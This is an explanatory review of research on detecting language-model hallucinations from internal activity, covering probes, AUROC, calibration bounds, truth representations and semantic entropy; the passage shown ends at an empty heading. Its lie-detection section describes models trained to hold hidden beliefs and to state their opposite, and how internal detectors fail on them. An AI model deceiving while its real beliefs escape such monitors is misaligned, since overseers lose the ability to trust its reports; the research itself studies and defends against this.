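# Can hallucination in language models be reduced to a measurable internal property, and what would count as evidence?

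## What does it mean to detect a hallucination from inside a model?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time computing how probable every possible next piece is. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is true. When a model produces a false or unsupported statement with no sign of doubt, researchers call the statement a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with openly available weights, for Kalai's birthday, including the words "if you know" in the prompt. Three attempts produced dates in July, June and January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

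A hallucinated answer can be worded just like a correct one. To find the error, a reader can consult a reference work, ask the same question again and compare the answers, or examine the numbers the model computes while it produces the text. A *detector* is any rule that scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination, and an internal detector bases its score on those numbers. Researchers have built many internal detectors that perform better than chance, but they disagree about what the scores measure. A high score could come from a distinct process in the model that produces hallucinations, from a by-product that tends to accompany error, or from features of the text and the test questions that have little to do with the model.

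### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a running sum to which each part of the network adds. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses "Haruki Murakami" as its example of a hallucinated answer to the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The correct answer is Jon Fosse.

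The model first cuts the question into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, from a table that it learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two further vectors to the one it receives. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token at layer ℓ as

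$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_{\ell}$ is the *hidden state* of that token at that layer. Interpretability researchers also call the running sum the residual stream.

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. For a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the hidden states at those positions by learned matrices and takes the weighted sum of the results. In the Nobel question, a head at the last position might put most of its weight on "Literature" and "2023", and the last hidden state would then carry information about the prize and the year.

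The feed-forward term works on one position at a time. The network multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the *neurons*. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this step as a kind of memory, in which each neuron switches on in response to a particular pattern and adds a particular vector to the hidden state. A neuron that responds to mentions of literary prizes might add a vector that raises the probability of novelists' names.

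After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$. That gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN is the normalisation and L is the last layer. A decoding rule picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

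The softmax always assigns a probability to every token, so the model can always produce a next token, even if it learned nothing in training about the right one. "I don't know" is only one possible continuation, alongside the names. The model does the same arithmetic whether it outputs "Fosse" or "Murakami", with no separate step that looks up the answer or marks it as checked. If hallucinations do have a distinct process, researchers have to look for it in which attention heads and neurons are active, and how strongly.

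A detector can take its input from any point along this chain: hidden states, attention weights, neuron activations or output probabilities. The input can come from the last token of the question, before the model has generated any of the answer, or from a token of the answer. A model with 32 layers that gives a ten-token answer has 320 hidden states to choose from in the answer alone.

### Which outputs count

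To build or test a detector, someone has to label a set of outputs as hallucinated or not, and researchers disagree about which outputs count as hallucinations.

The oldest sense of "hallucination" in this literature describes output that departs from a source text. Liu and colleagues trace it to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied the word to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. They came to call a statement that contradicts the source an *intrinsic* hallucination, and one that the source neither supports nor contradicts an *extrinsic* hallucination.

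Once people began to question models without supplying a document, researchers began to check answers against facts about the world rather than against a source. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is factually wrong or lacks external support. The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one standard but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by a question about where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on open-domain question answering might accept it as true.

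*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper, distinguishes hallucination from factual error. It defines a hallucination as an output inconsistent with the model's training data or with its prompt. After the 2024 Paris Games, a model whose training data end in September 2023 would be wrong to name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, but it would not be hallucinating, because its answer agrees with its data. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and the model answers "Paris" when asked what the document states, that is a hallucination, even though the Games were held in Paris.

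Liu and colleagues want evaluators to spell such choices out by specifying a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world is available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source to follow when two disagree). An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under that specification. This definition unifies the older ones, but it doesn't distinguish a long answer with one wrong date from a wholly invented one.

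*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a confident incorrect response, and counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Confidence in this sense is a property of the wording. A model can give "Murakami" a probability of 0.3, with the rest spread over several other names, and still select it and print it without a hedge. An internal detector may therefore be able to detect uncertainty that the text does not show.

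Kim and colleagues also examined how researchers define hallucination in the 91 text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 32 defined it as confident or plausible error, 36 as any factual error, even if hedged, 19 as output unfaithful to a source, and 4 as output that contradicts itself. About two thirds of the papers therefore used a definition under which a model can hallucinate without sounding confident. In a survey of 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and 4 said their own work did this. Searching by title misses research on the same errors under headings such as truthfulness, and sorting papers into categories takes judgement.

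Whether a detector appears to succeed depends partly on how hallucination is defined. Kim and colleagues re-ran seven uncertainty-based detectors, and responses that openly expressed doubt received the highest average scores. Those scores look like good detection if every wrong or missing answer counts as a hallucination, but they are false alarms under Kim and colleagues' own definition. From here on, *hallucination* means a confident, fluent output that is false or unsupported, unless a study's own definition is given alongside it.

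### Probes, labels and scores

Many internal detectors are *probes*. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic idea: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. He had linguistic properties in mind, but the recipe carries over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the linear form as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_{\ell} + b)$$

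The probe multiplies the hidden state by learned weights W, adds a constant b, and applies a function g that can map the result to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for hallucinations, a researcher might run a model on 2,000 questions with known answers, store one hidden state for each response, and mark each response right or wrong. She then adjusts W and b until wrong responses tend to score high and right ones low.

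The mark is a *correctness label*, which records only whether the output was right, not how the model produced it. The model may answer "Murakami" because training left no usable trace of the 2023 winner, or because his name appears so often alongside mentions of the prize that it overrides a trace that does exist. Both errors get the same label, and a lucky guess gets the same label as a correct answer from memory.

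The usual measure of a detector's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three hallucinated outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a hallucinated output with a correct one. The 0.9 is higher than all three of the correct outputs' scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The hallucinated output therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is about 0.78. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

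This calculation uses only the order of the scores. Halving all six scores would leave AUROC at 0.78, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of error. The result also depends on which outputs are compared. If most of the wrong answers in a test set are about obscure athletes and most of the right ones are about capital cities, a score that only separates sport from geography will get a high AUROC.

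### Five claims a detector might support

Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on questions it did not see in training. One could draw at least five conclusions from this result, some much stronger than others.

The most modest claim, the *prediction claim*, is that the score predicts errors on data like the data the researcher fitted it on. This extends the bare result only to new questions of the same kind. An AUROC near 0.5 on a new sample from the same source would refute it. The prediction claim may be enough for someone who wants to filter one model's answers to one type of question, since they don't need to know why the score works.

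Someone who makes the *general-measure claim* also holds that the score keeps its meaning when the subject, task or prompt wording changes. The test is to fit the probe once and apply it elsewhere without refitting. If a probe fitted on trivia falls to chance on medical questions, or scores right answers above wrong ones there, the claim fails. Fitting a new probe for medicine doesn't change this, because two probes that each work on their own subject support two separate prediction claims. Alansari and Luqman note that detectors which compare texts by their vector representations can lose accuracy outside their original domain.

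*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives one reason to expect such failures. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to find a concept in representations that did not contain it. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probes were right about 50% of the time, as expected. As the correlation in the data grew, the probes became more accurate, although the concept was still absent, because they were detecting the feature for the main task. A probe for error could similarly be detecting rare names or hard questions, and it would fail where those don't correlate with error.

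The *mechanism claim* is that the score tracks a process inside the model that causes the errors, rather than merely correlating with them. A mechanism could operate in one subject and nowhere else, so this claim does not imply the general-measure claim. Probe accuracy alone gives the mechanism claim little support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a hidden state can contain information the later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that probes can reach high accuracy even on control tasks with random labels. It also notes that when many neurons carry overlapping information, a probe limited to a few of them selects among them more or less arbitrarily, so a list of "hallucination neurons" could easily have contained others.

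Researchers can test the mechanism claim by changing the process that the score supposedly tracks. If the change is large enough to move the score but the model makes the same errors as before, the process was not producing those errors. For the test to be fair, whoever makes the claim has to state beforehand where in the network the process runs.

The *regime claim* adds that the process behind hallucinations is distinct from the one behind correct answers. A mechanism that produces hallucinations may also produce correct answers. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. It would be right about once in 365 attempts, by the same process that produces the wrong dates. A probe could predict errors very well by detecting this guessing, even though guessing also produces the correct answers. Correct answers produced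 by the same components, working in the same way as in hallucinations, would refute the regime claim.

Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. They argue that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification". They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, they show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there only once, a model fresh from its initial training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. No special process is needed to explain why these errors occur, but the proof does not use the transformer's internal structure, so it cannot rule out such a process.

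The *reduction claim* is the strongest. It holds that hallucinating is nothing more than being in a certain internal state, just as a gas's temperature is nothing more than the motion of its molecules. The regime claim allows exceptions, such as a distinct process that usually produces falsehoods but occasionally produces a truth, whereas a single exception would refute the reduction claim. That exception could be a pair of outputs that share the internal state when only one is a hallucination, or a hallucination that arises outside the state. An AUROC of 1 would not establish the reduction claim, because a perfect ranking on one test set does not rule out an exception in another.

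## Could being wrong be an internal property of a model at all?

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in 2024 and never changes its weights again. In March 2025 someone asks it who the pope is, and it correctly answers "Francis". In June 2025, a month after the conclave elected Leo XIV, someone types the same question. The model has the same weights and receives the same tokens, so it computes the same hidden states and output probabilities. It answers "Francis" again, which is now false.

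A detector that reads only the model's internal activity has to give both answers the same score, because its input is the same both times. Whether the answer is false therefore depends on the world as well as the computation, just as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, without anything changing in him. If every confident falsehood is a hallucination, this refutes the reduction claim, because the two answers share an internal state and only one of them is a hallucination.

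Putting today's date in the prompt, as many deployed systems do, doesn't make being wrong an internal property. The hidden states in June would then differ from those in March, but the difference would contain no information about the conclave. If Francis had still been pope in June, the same date and question would have produced the same hidden states and a true answer. The argument also applies to facts that don't change. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model runs the same computation whichever day that person was born, and its guess is right only if it happens to match the actual date.

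### What each reply saves

One response is to give up the claim that being wrong is an internal property, and claim only that an internal score correlates with being wrong. Most facts in a typical test set don't change for years, and an internal score could predict errors about them very well. Such a score could be useful without measuring falsehood itself, just as a smoke alarm is useful although it detects particles rather than fire. But its accuracy would depend on something outside the model. Suppose a detector gives low error scores to 500 answers about office-holders, all of them true in March. If elections and deaths make 40 of these answers false by December, the detector misses all 40, although neither it nor the model has changed. Anyone who makes this weaker claim also still has to explain what the score tracks, since it isn't falsehood.

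Another option is to change what "hallucination" means. Bang and colleagues define it by comparing an output with the training data or the prompt. They argue that factual accuracy needs an outside authority on what is true, whereas "an oracle for hallucination can be defined internally with respect to the model". Under their definition, "Francis" is not a hallucination in either month because it agrees with the training data, which doesn't change with the news.

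Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This excludes many confident falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory that a model repeats from a web page. The training data are also not inside the model in any ordinary sense. Only the weights remain after training, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training text. Bang and colleagues therefore generate questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it, and they also ask about things that don't exist, which no training data could support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the use of Wikipedia as a documented approximation of what a model saw in training. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it can't establish whether an arbitrary sentence had support somewhere in the corpus.

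Comparing the output with what the model has stored would be a properly internal standard, but Kim and colleagues note that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge. As a substitute, they reword the question without adding hints, vary the instructions and decoding settings, and treat the knowledge as accessible if any variant gets the correct answer. Failing on every variant doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer, because another rewording might still elicit it. Kim and colleagues call the resulting labels "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties". The labels also depend on an answer key. If the key changes from Francis to Leo, the model goes from correct to wrong under every rewording, though its stored information is the same.

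The remaining reply is to include the model's training history in the definition of hallucination. A burn from the sun and a burn from a heat lamp can leave skin in the same condition, but only the first is a sunburn. Similarly, an answer might count as a hallucination if training never connected it, in the right way, to evidence for what it states. Suppose a birthday appears once in the corpus, the model retains nothing of it, and later guesses the right date. Comparing the answer with the training data would wrongly count it as supported, because it matches the corpus by chance. Under a definition that includes history, the answer can count as unsupported. Such a definition can also distinguish "Francis", which the model learned from good but outdated evidence, from a date it guessed without any.

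If hallucination depends on how a model reached its current state, researchers can't detect it from that state alone, because two models could in principle reach the same state by different routes. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the training records, and perhaps a second model trained without the relevant documents. An internal score could at best be evidence about that history.

### Why ordinary prediction produces falsehoods

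The pope example concerns an answer that used to be right. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) find that a model that predicts text well enough should still produce falsehoods, at a rate one can estimate, even if the world never changes and the training data contain no mistakes.

They work with *factoids*, arbitrary pieces of information that no rule can settle. Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Write $g(y)$ for the probability that the model generates factoid $y$, and $p(y)$ for how often $y$ occurs in the language it trained on. The model is calibrated, in their sense, if for every value $z$

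$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(y) \mid g(y)=z\,]=z$$

A model is calibrated in this sense if the factoids it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in real text. This condition applies to the model's own output, unlike the calibration of a detector's scores, and it concerns whole facts rather than single words. Kalai and Vempala point out that an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two is naturally calibrated word by word, but mostly produces gibberish.

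The other ingredient is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. This share estimates the chance that a new document will contain a fact the data missed, a method called Good–Turing estimation. For example, a birdwatcher might have 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she saw only once. If one sighting is removed at random, the chance that its species is absent from the other 99 is exactly 20%. So about 20% is a fair guess for the chance that her next sighting will be of a species she hasn't seen before.

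With probability at least 99% over the draw of the training data, Kalai and Vempala's simplest result is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of examples whose fact appears once and $n$ is the number of documents. The idea behind it is fairly simple. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for facts it has not seen, about as much as those facts have in real text. It can't tell which unseen factoids are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods.

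The bound's conditions are strict: documents are independent, each contains at most one factoid, the training data contains only true factoids, and all unseen factoids are equally likely. *Innovation* (2026) notes that if the last condition is relaxed so that unseen factoids can differ in expected frequency, the correction grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out.

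If 200,000 of a million lunch posts state facts that appear only once, and the other 800,000 state 100,000 facts eight times each, the once-only share is 20%, because it counts training examples. As a share of distinct facts, it would be two thirds. If there are a million false lunches for every true one, the two corrections are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model should generate falsehoods at least 19% of the time. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.2, the bound is below zero, so it doesn't imply any falsehoods.

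For birthdays this version of the result is useless. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and 300/364 is about 0.82, which wipes out the 20%. The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues repairs this. It covers models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know", and gives, again with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

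Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question gets an actual answer exactly once, $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, and $\delta$ is miscalibration. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is an independent random draw. With $s$ at 20% and 364 wrong dates, the second term is 0.0055. With a hundred million examples, the third term is about 0.015, and a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term is 0.118, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. The bound therefore gets close to 20% only as the data grow. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about 20% in the same setting, so the bound can't be much improved for large data.

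Kalai and colleagues measure $\delta$ at a single threshold. For birthdays, they compare how often real text and the model's own output contain answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. If the two shares differ, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would improve the model's prediction score. Training that minimises prediction error should therefore keep $\delta$ small, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. So the training that makes a model a good predictor also makes it produce false birthdays.

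Both papers state limits to that conclusion. It applies to models fresh from initial training. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated. Further training can push a model in that direction, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate arithmetic or facts that appear several times in the training data. They include references to articles among these repeated facts, since an article's title usually appears in many places. Models have been notorious for inventing references, so those errors need some other explanation, such as limited capacity.

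A model's internal state could still indicate that it doesn't know a fact. If a person's birthday was absent from the training data, no internal signal can pick out the right date from the 364 wrong ones, but a signal could easily mark the birthday as one the model never learned. A nearly flat distribution over the 365 dates would be such a signal. Kalai and Vempala regard their result as consistent with experiments in which researchers identified hallucinations from a model's internal state or token probabilities.

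An internal sign that a model doesn't know the answer would still not show that its answer is wrong. Imagine a model that answers 800 questions from memory, all correctly, and guesses on another 200, and a detector that gives every guess 1 and every memory 0. If the questions ask for birthdays, nearly all the guesses are wrong, and the detector's AUROC for wrong answers is above 0.999 (counting a tie as half a win). If they are true-or-false questions, about 100 guesses are right and AUROC falls to 0.94, even though the detector still separates guesses from memories perfectly.

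### One kind of state or many

The claim that a hallucination is an internal state can mean two things. One is *token identity*, the claim that each particular hallucination is some particular event inside a model. "Token" here is the philosophical term for a single instance of a kind, not a unit of text. Token identity is easy to accept and commits us to little, because each correct answer is also an event inside a model. The pope example is compatible with it, since "false" can describe how the event in June relates to the world.

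The reduction claim is a claim of *type identity*, which means that hallucination as a kind is the same thing as some internal kind, so that wherever one occurs the other does too. Changing facts are one problem for this claim. Another is that one kind of thing may be built in many ways, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. For example, people can pay a debt with coins, a cheque or a bank transfer, and no physical property unites the three. Jerry Fodor used this style of argument in 1974 against the view that every science must reduce to physics.

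The confident, wrong answers called hallucinations seem to arise in ways that have little in common. A model may guess a birthday it never learned. It may write "Murakami" because his name often comes up in discussions of the Nobel Prize. Kalai and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They think this is partly because the model receives chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of individual letters.

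The variety across models may be even greater. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, borrow the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, each with a different arrangement of branches inside. Two models that give the same wrong answer may likewise produce it through different internal processes.

There are two decent replies. The identity could hold for only one model and one sort of error, which would still be worth knowing, though a score based on it would not measure hallucination in general. Or the different routes to error could converge. Guessing, misleading association and mangled spelling might all leave the model in some common state just before it answers, and a single measure would then cover them despite their different causes. Philosophy can't settle whether they do. Defining the internal kind as a list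 of every route found so far doesn't help, since the list would give no guidance about the next one.

### What would make a state a representation of truth?

Some researchers look for a model's own mark of whether a sentence is true, rather than a state of error, and hope to catch outputs that conflict with that mark. Even if such a mark exists, this method would catch only some hallucinations. In June 2025 the frozen model would presumably mark "the pope is Francis" as true, so the method would miss that error. A conflict between output and mark is closer to a lie than to a mistake, which is why much of this work is called lie detection.

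Levinstein and Herrmann tested one such method on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. They trained probes on hidden states for true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on statements about science. The probes classified 81 to 83% correctly, depending on the layer. When the science statements were negated, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is below chance. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised it to only 53 to 60%. A probe that responded to the familiar pairing of "earth" and "sun" and ignored "doesn't" would behave roughly like this. Whatever the explanation, the probes had learned something that predicted truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

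Herrmann and Levinstein's follow-up paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The state, as read by the probe, should be correct on matters the model ought to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model could be trained on nothing but lies. They chose truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs, if a model has them, help explain why it performs well. This restricts the test to settled facts that the training data cover, so a question about a new pope would be a poor choice. But on settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe can't distinguish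 truth from these properties unless the test includes sentences where they differ.

Coherence is the second standard. If the state marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. However, a state that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent, so coherence can't single out truth either. Exact coherence may also be too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little of it in model representations and recommends using the formal theory to measure how far they depart from it.

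Uniformity, which is close to the general-measure claim, requires that one way of reading the model's state work across subjects. A model would fail this standard if truth lay along one direction in its hidden states for geography and the opposite direction for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence of such failure in Marks and Tegmark's work, which found different directions for plain and negated statements about cities. They add that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience for the researcher. A model could track truth in different ways for different subjects, and a better method would one day be able to read it.

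The last standard is use, meaning that the model should rely on the state when it produces its output. Like the mechanism claim, this standard is about causes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If a researcher shifts its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become more likely to pick the newspaper. But it is hard to know what change to expect, because a deceptive model also benefits from an accurate record of the truth, which it uses to say something else.

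Recent tests suggest that existing probes don't meet these standards reliably. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play characters with false views of the world, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people then reviewed. Many of the eight published probes they applied failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character and a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports better results for plain factual statements, with a probe ranking true above false with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. However, it warns that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

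Testing a lie detector properly requires models that verifiably represent the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models with trained-in hidden beliefs, which he verified in the reasoning the models write before answering. Every detector based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. That figure is partly an artefact, because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in the written reasoning.

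## Which internal quantities have been proposed, and how are they computed?

The simplest internal score for an answer is the probability that the model gave it. Long answers get lower probabilities than short ones, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1. Researchers therefore usually average over the tokens and report the *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

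Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 1.8. A higher value means the model gave the answer's tokens lower probabilities on average. Rare words still raise the figure, so a correct answer with an unusual surname can score worse than a wrong one with a common surname. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity on three models and four question datasets and reported AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.78. Most other detectors are attempts to improve on perplexity.

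### Classifiers trained on hidden states

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because its truth affects what text is likely to follow. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

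To look for such a record, they compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For most topics they started from a table of facts and made false statements by borrowing a value from another row, so that hydrogen had an atomic number of 1 in one sentence and 34 in another. They fed the statements to a language model, stored the 4,096 numbers of one layer's hidden state, and trained a small neural network on them. Leaving out constants, their classifier, SAPLMA, computes

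$$\hat{p}(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(W_4\, r(W_3\, r(W_2\, r(W_1 h_{\ell})))\big)$$

The function r replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights W are learned from five topics, and the classifier is tested on the sixth. With Facebook's OPT-6.7b, a classifier on layer 20 of 32 was right 71% of the time on average, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. On the last layer, the average was 64%. The same classifier trained on the output of BERT, an older language model, was right only 54% of the time.

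The labels mark whether sentences that the researchers wrote are true, rather than whether the model's own claims are correct. The model processed the sentence saying that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34, but never claimed it. A classifier that separates the true sentences from the false ones may have learned something about truth, or about how the model responds to an odd pairing of words. Probes of this type scored below chance on Levinstein and Herrmann's negated statements, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

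Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, train on the model's own answers instead. They put each question to the model once and ask GPT-4o to compare the answer with a reference answer, which gives a label y of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Their detector takes the hidden states of one middle layer and outputs p, an estimated probability that the model can answer correctly. Training adjusts the detector to reduce the cross-entropy

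$$-\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If p is 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when the answer is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong. The labels affect the detector only through this penalty, so training favors any feature of the hidden states that separates right from wrong answers in the data.

The DRIFT detector doesn't compare layers, although its name suggests movement from one to the next. (The *PARALLAX* paper uses the same name for a different probe.) Bhatnagar and colleagues hypothesize that middle layers contain signs of confidence that the last few layers discard, since predicting the next token doesn't require them. When they trained a separate detector on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC peaked at 0.88 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined. The peak was near layer 14 of 32 in a Llama 2 model and layer 28 of 35 in a Gemma 3 model. These results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it,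 because the last layers may still contain the information in a form that a small classifier doesn't detect.

One version of the detector uses only the hidden states of the question. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 over three models and four datasets, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 for the version that also uses the answer. The question-only score is computed before the model generates anything, so it is the same whether the model then writes "Fosse" or "Murakami". At best, it estimates how likely the model is to get the question right. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that their method detects cases in which the model is uncertain but answers anyway, and that it can't detect errors caused by false training data or faulty reasoning.

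### Disagreement between sampled answers

A model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time someone asks. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues built a detector on this idea, *semantic entropy*, and published it in *Nature* in 2024. It starts by sampling several answers to the same question, often ten. A second language model then sorts them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Jon Fosse" and "It was Fosse" count as one answer. The score is the entropy of the groups:

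$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers that fall in group c. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it.

Suppose that seven of ten answers to the Nobel question mean Fosse, two mean Murakami and one means Annie Ernaux. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30. If all ten answers are "Murakami", there is one group with a share of 1, so the score is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy therefore can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

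Each question also has a single score, so in the example the seven correct answers and the three wrong ones all get 0.80. A lower score does not always mean that a given answer is more likely to be right. If five answers meant Fosse and five Murakami, the entropy would fall to 0.69, although the share of wrong answers would rise from 30% to 50%.

The calculation uses no correctness labels, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues reduce this computation by training a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. They sample answers to a set of training questions, compute the entropies, and split them into high and low at a threshold. Then they fit a logistic regression, which is a linear probe of the form given earlier with σ as its last step. Its output is the predicted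 probability that the entropy is high.

After training, the probe needs one hidden state and no sampling. In some experiments, that state comes from the last position before the answer begins, so the score is again a property of the question. Because the training targets come from semantic entropy, the probe also learns to miss consistent errors. A question to which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten is labeled low entropy in the training set.

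Kossen and colleagues argue that their semantic entropy probes have advantages over probes trained directly on correctness. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, which trained and tested detectors on separate parts of the same datasets, SAPLMA, a probe trained on correctness, had the higher AUROC in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The semantic entropy probes scored between 0.64 and 0.78. This doesn't settle which kind of probe is better, because one trained on correctness labels should do better when the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Semantic entropy itself scored between 0.58 and 0.81 in Bhatnagar and colleagues' tests, and their detector scored higher in all 12 combinations when given the answer's hidden states. That detector was trained on thousands of labelled answers, whereas semantic entropy used none.

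### The geometry of hidden states

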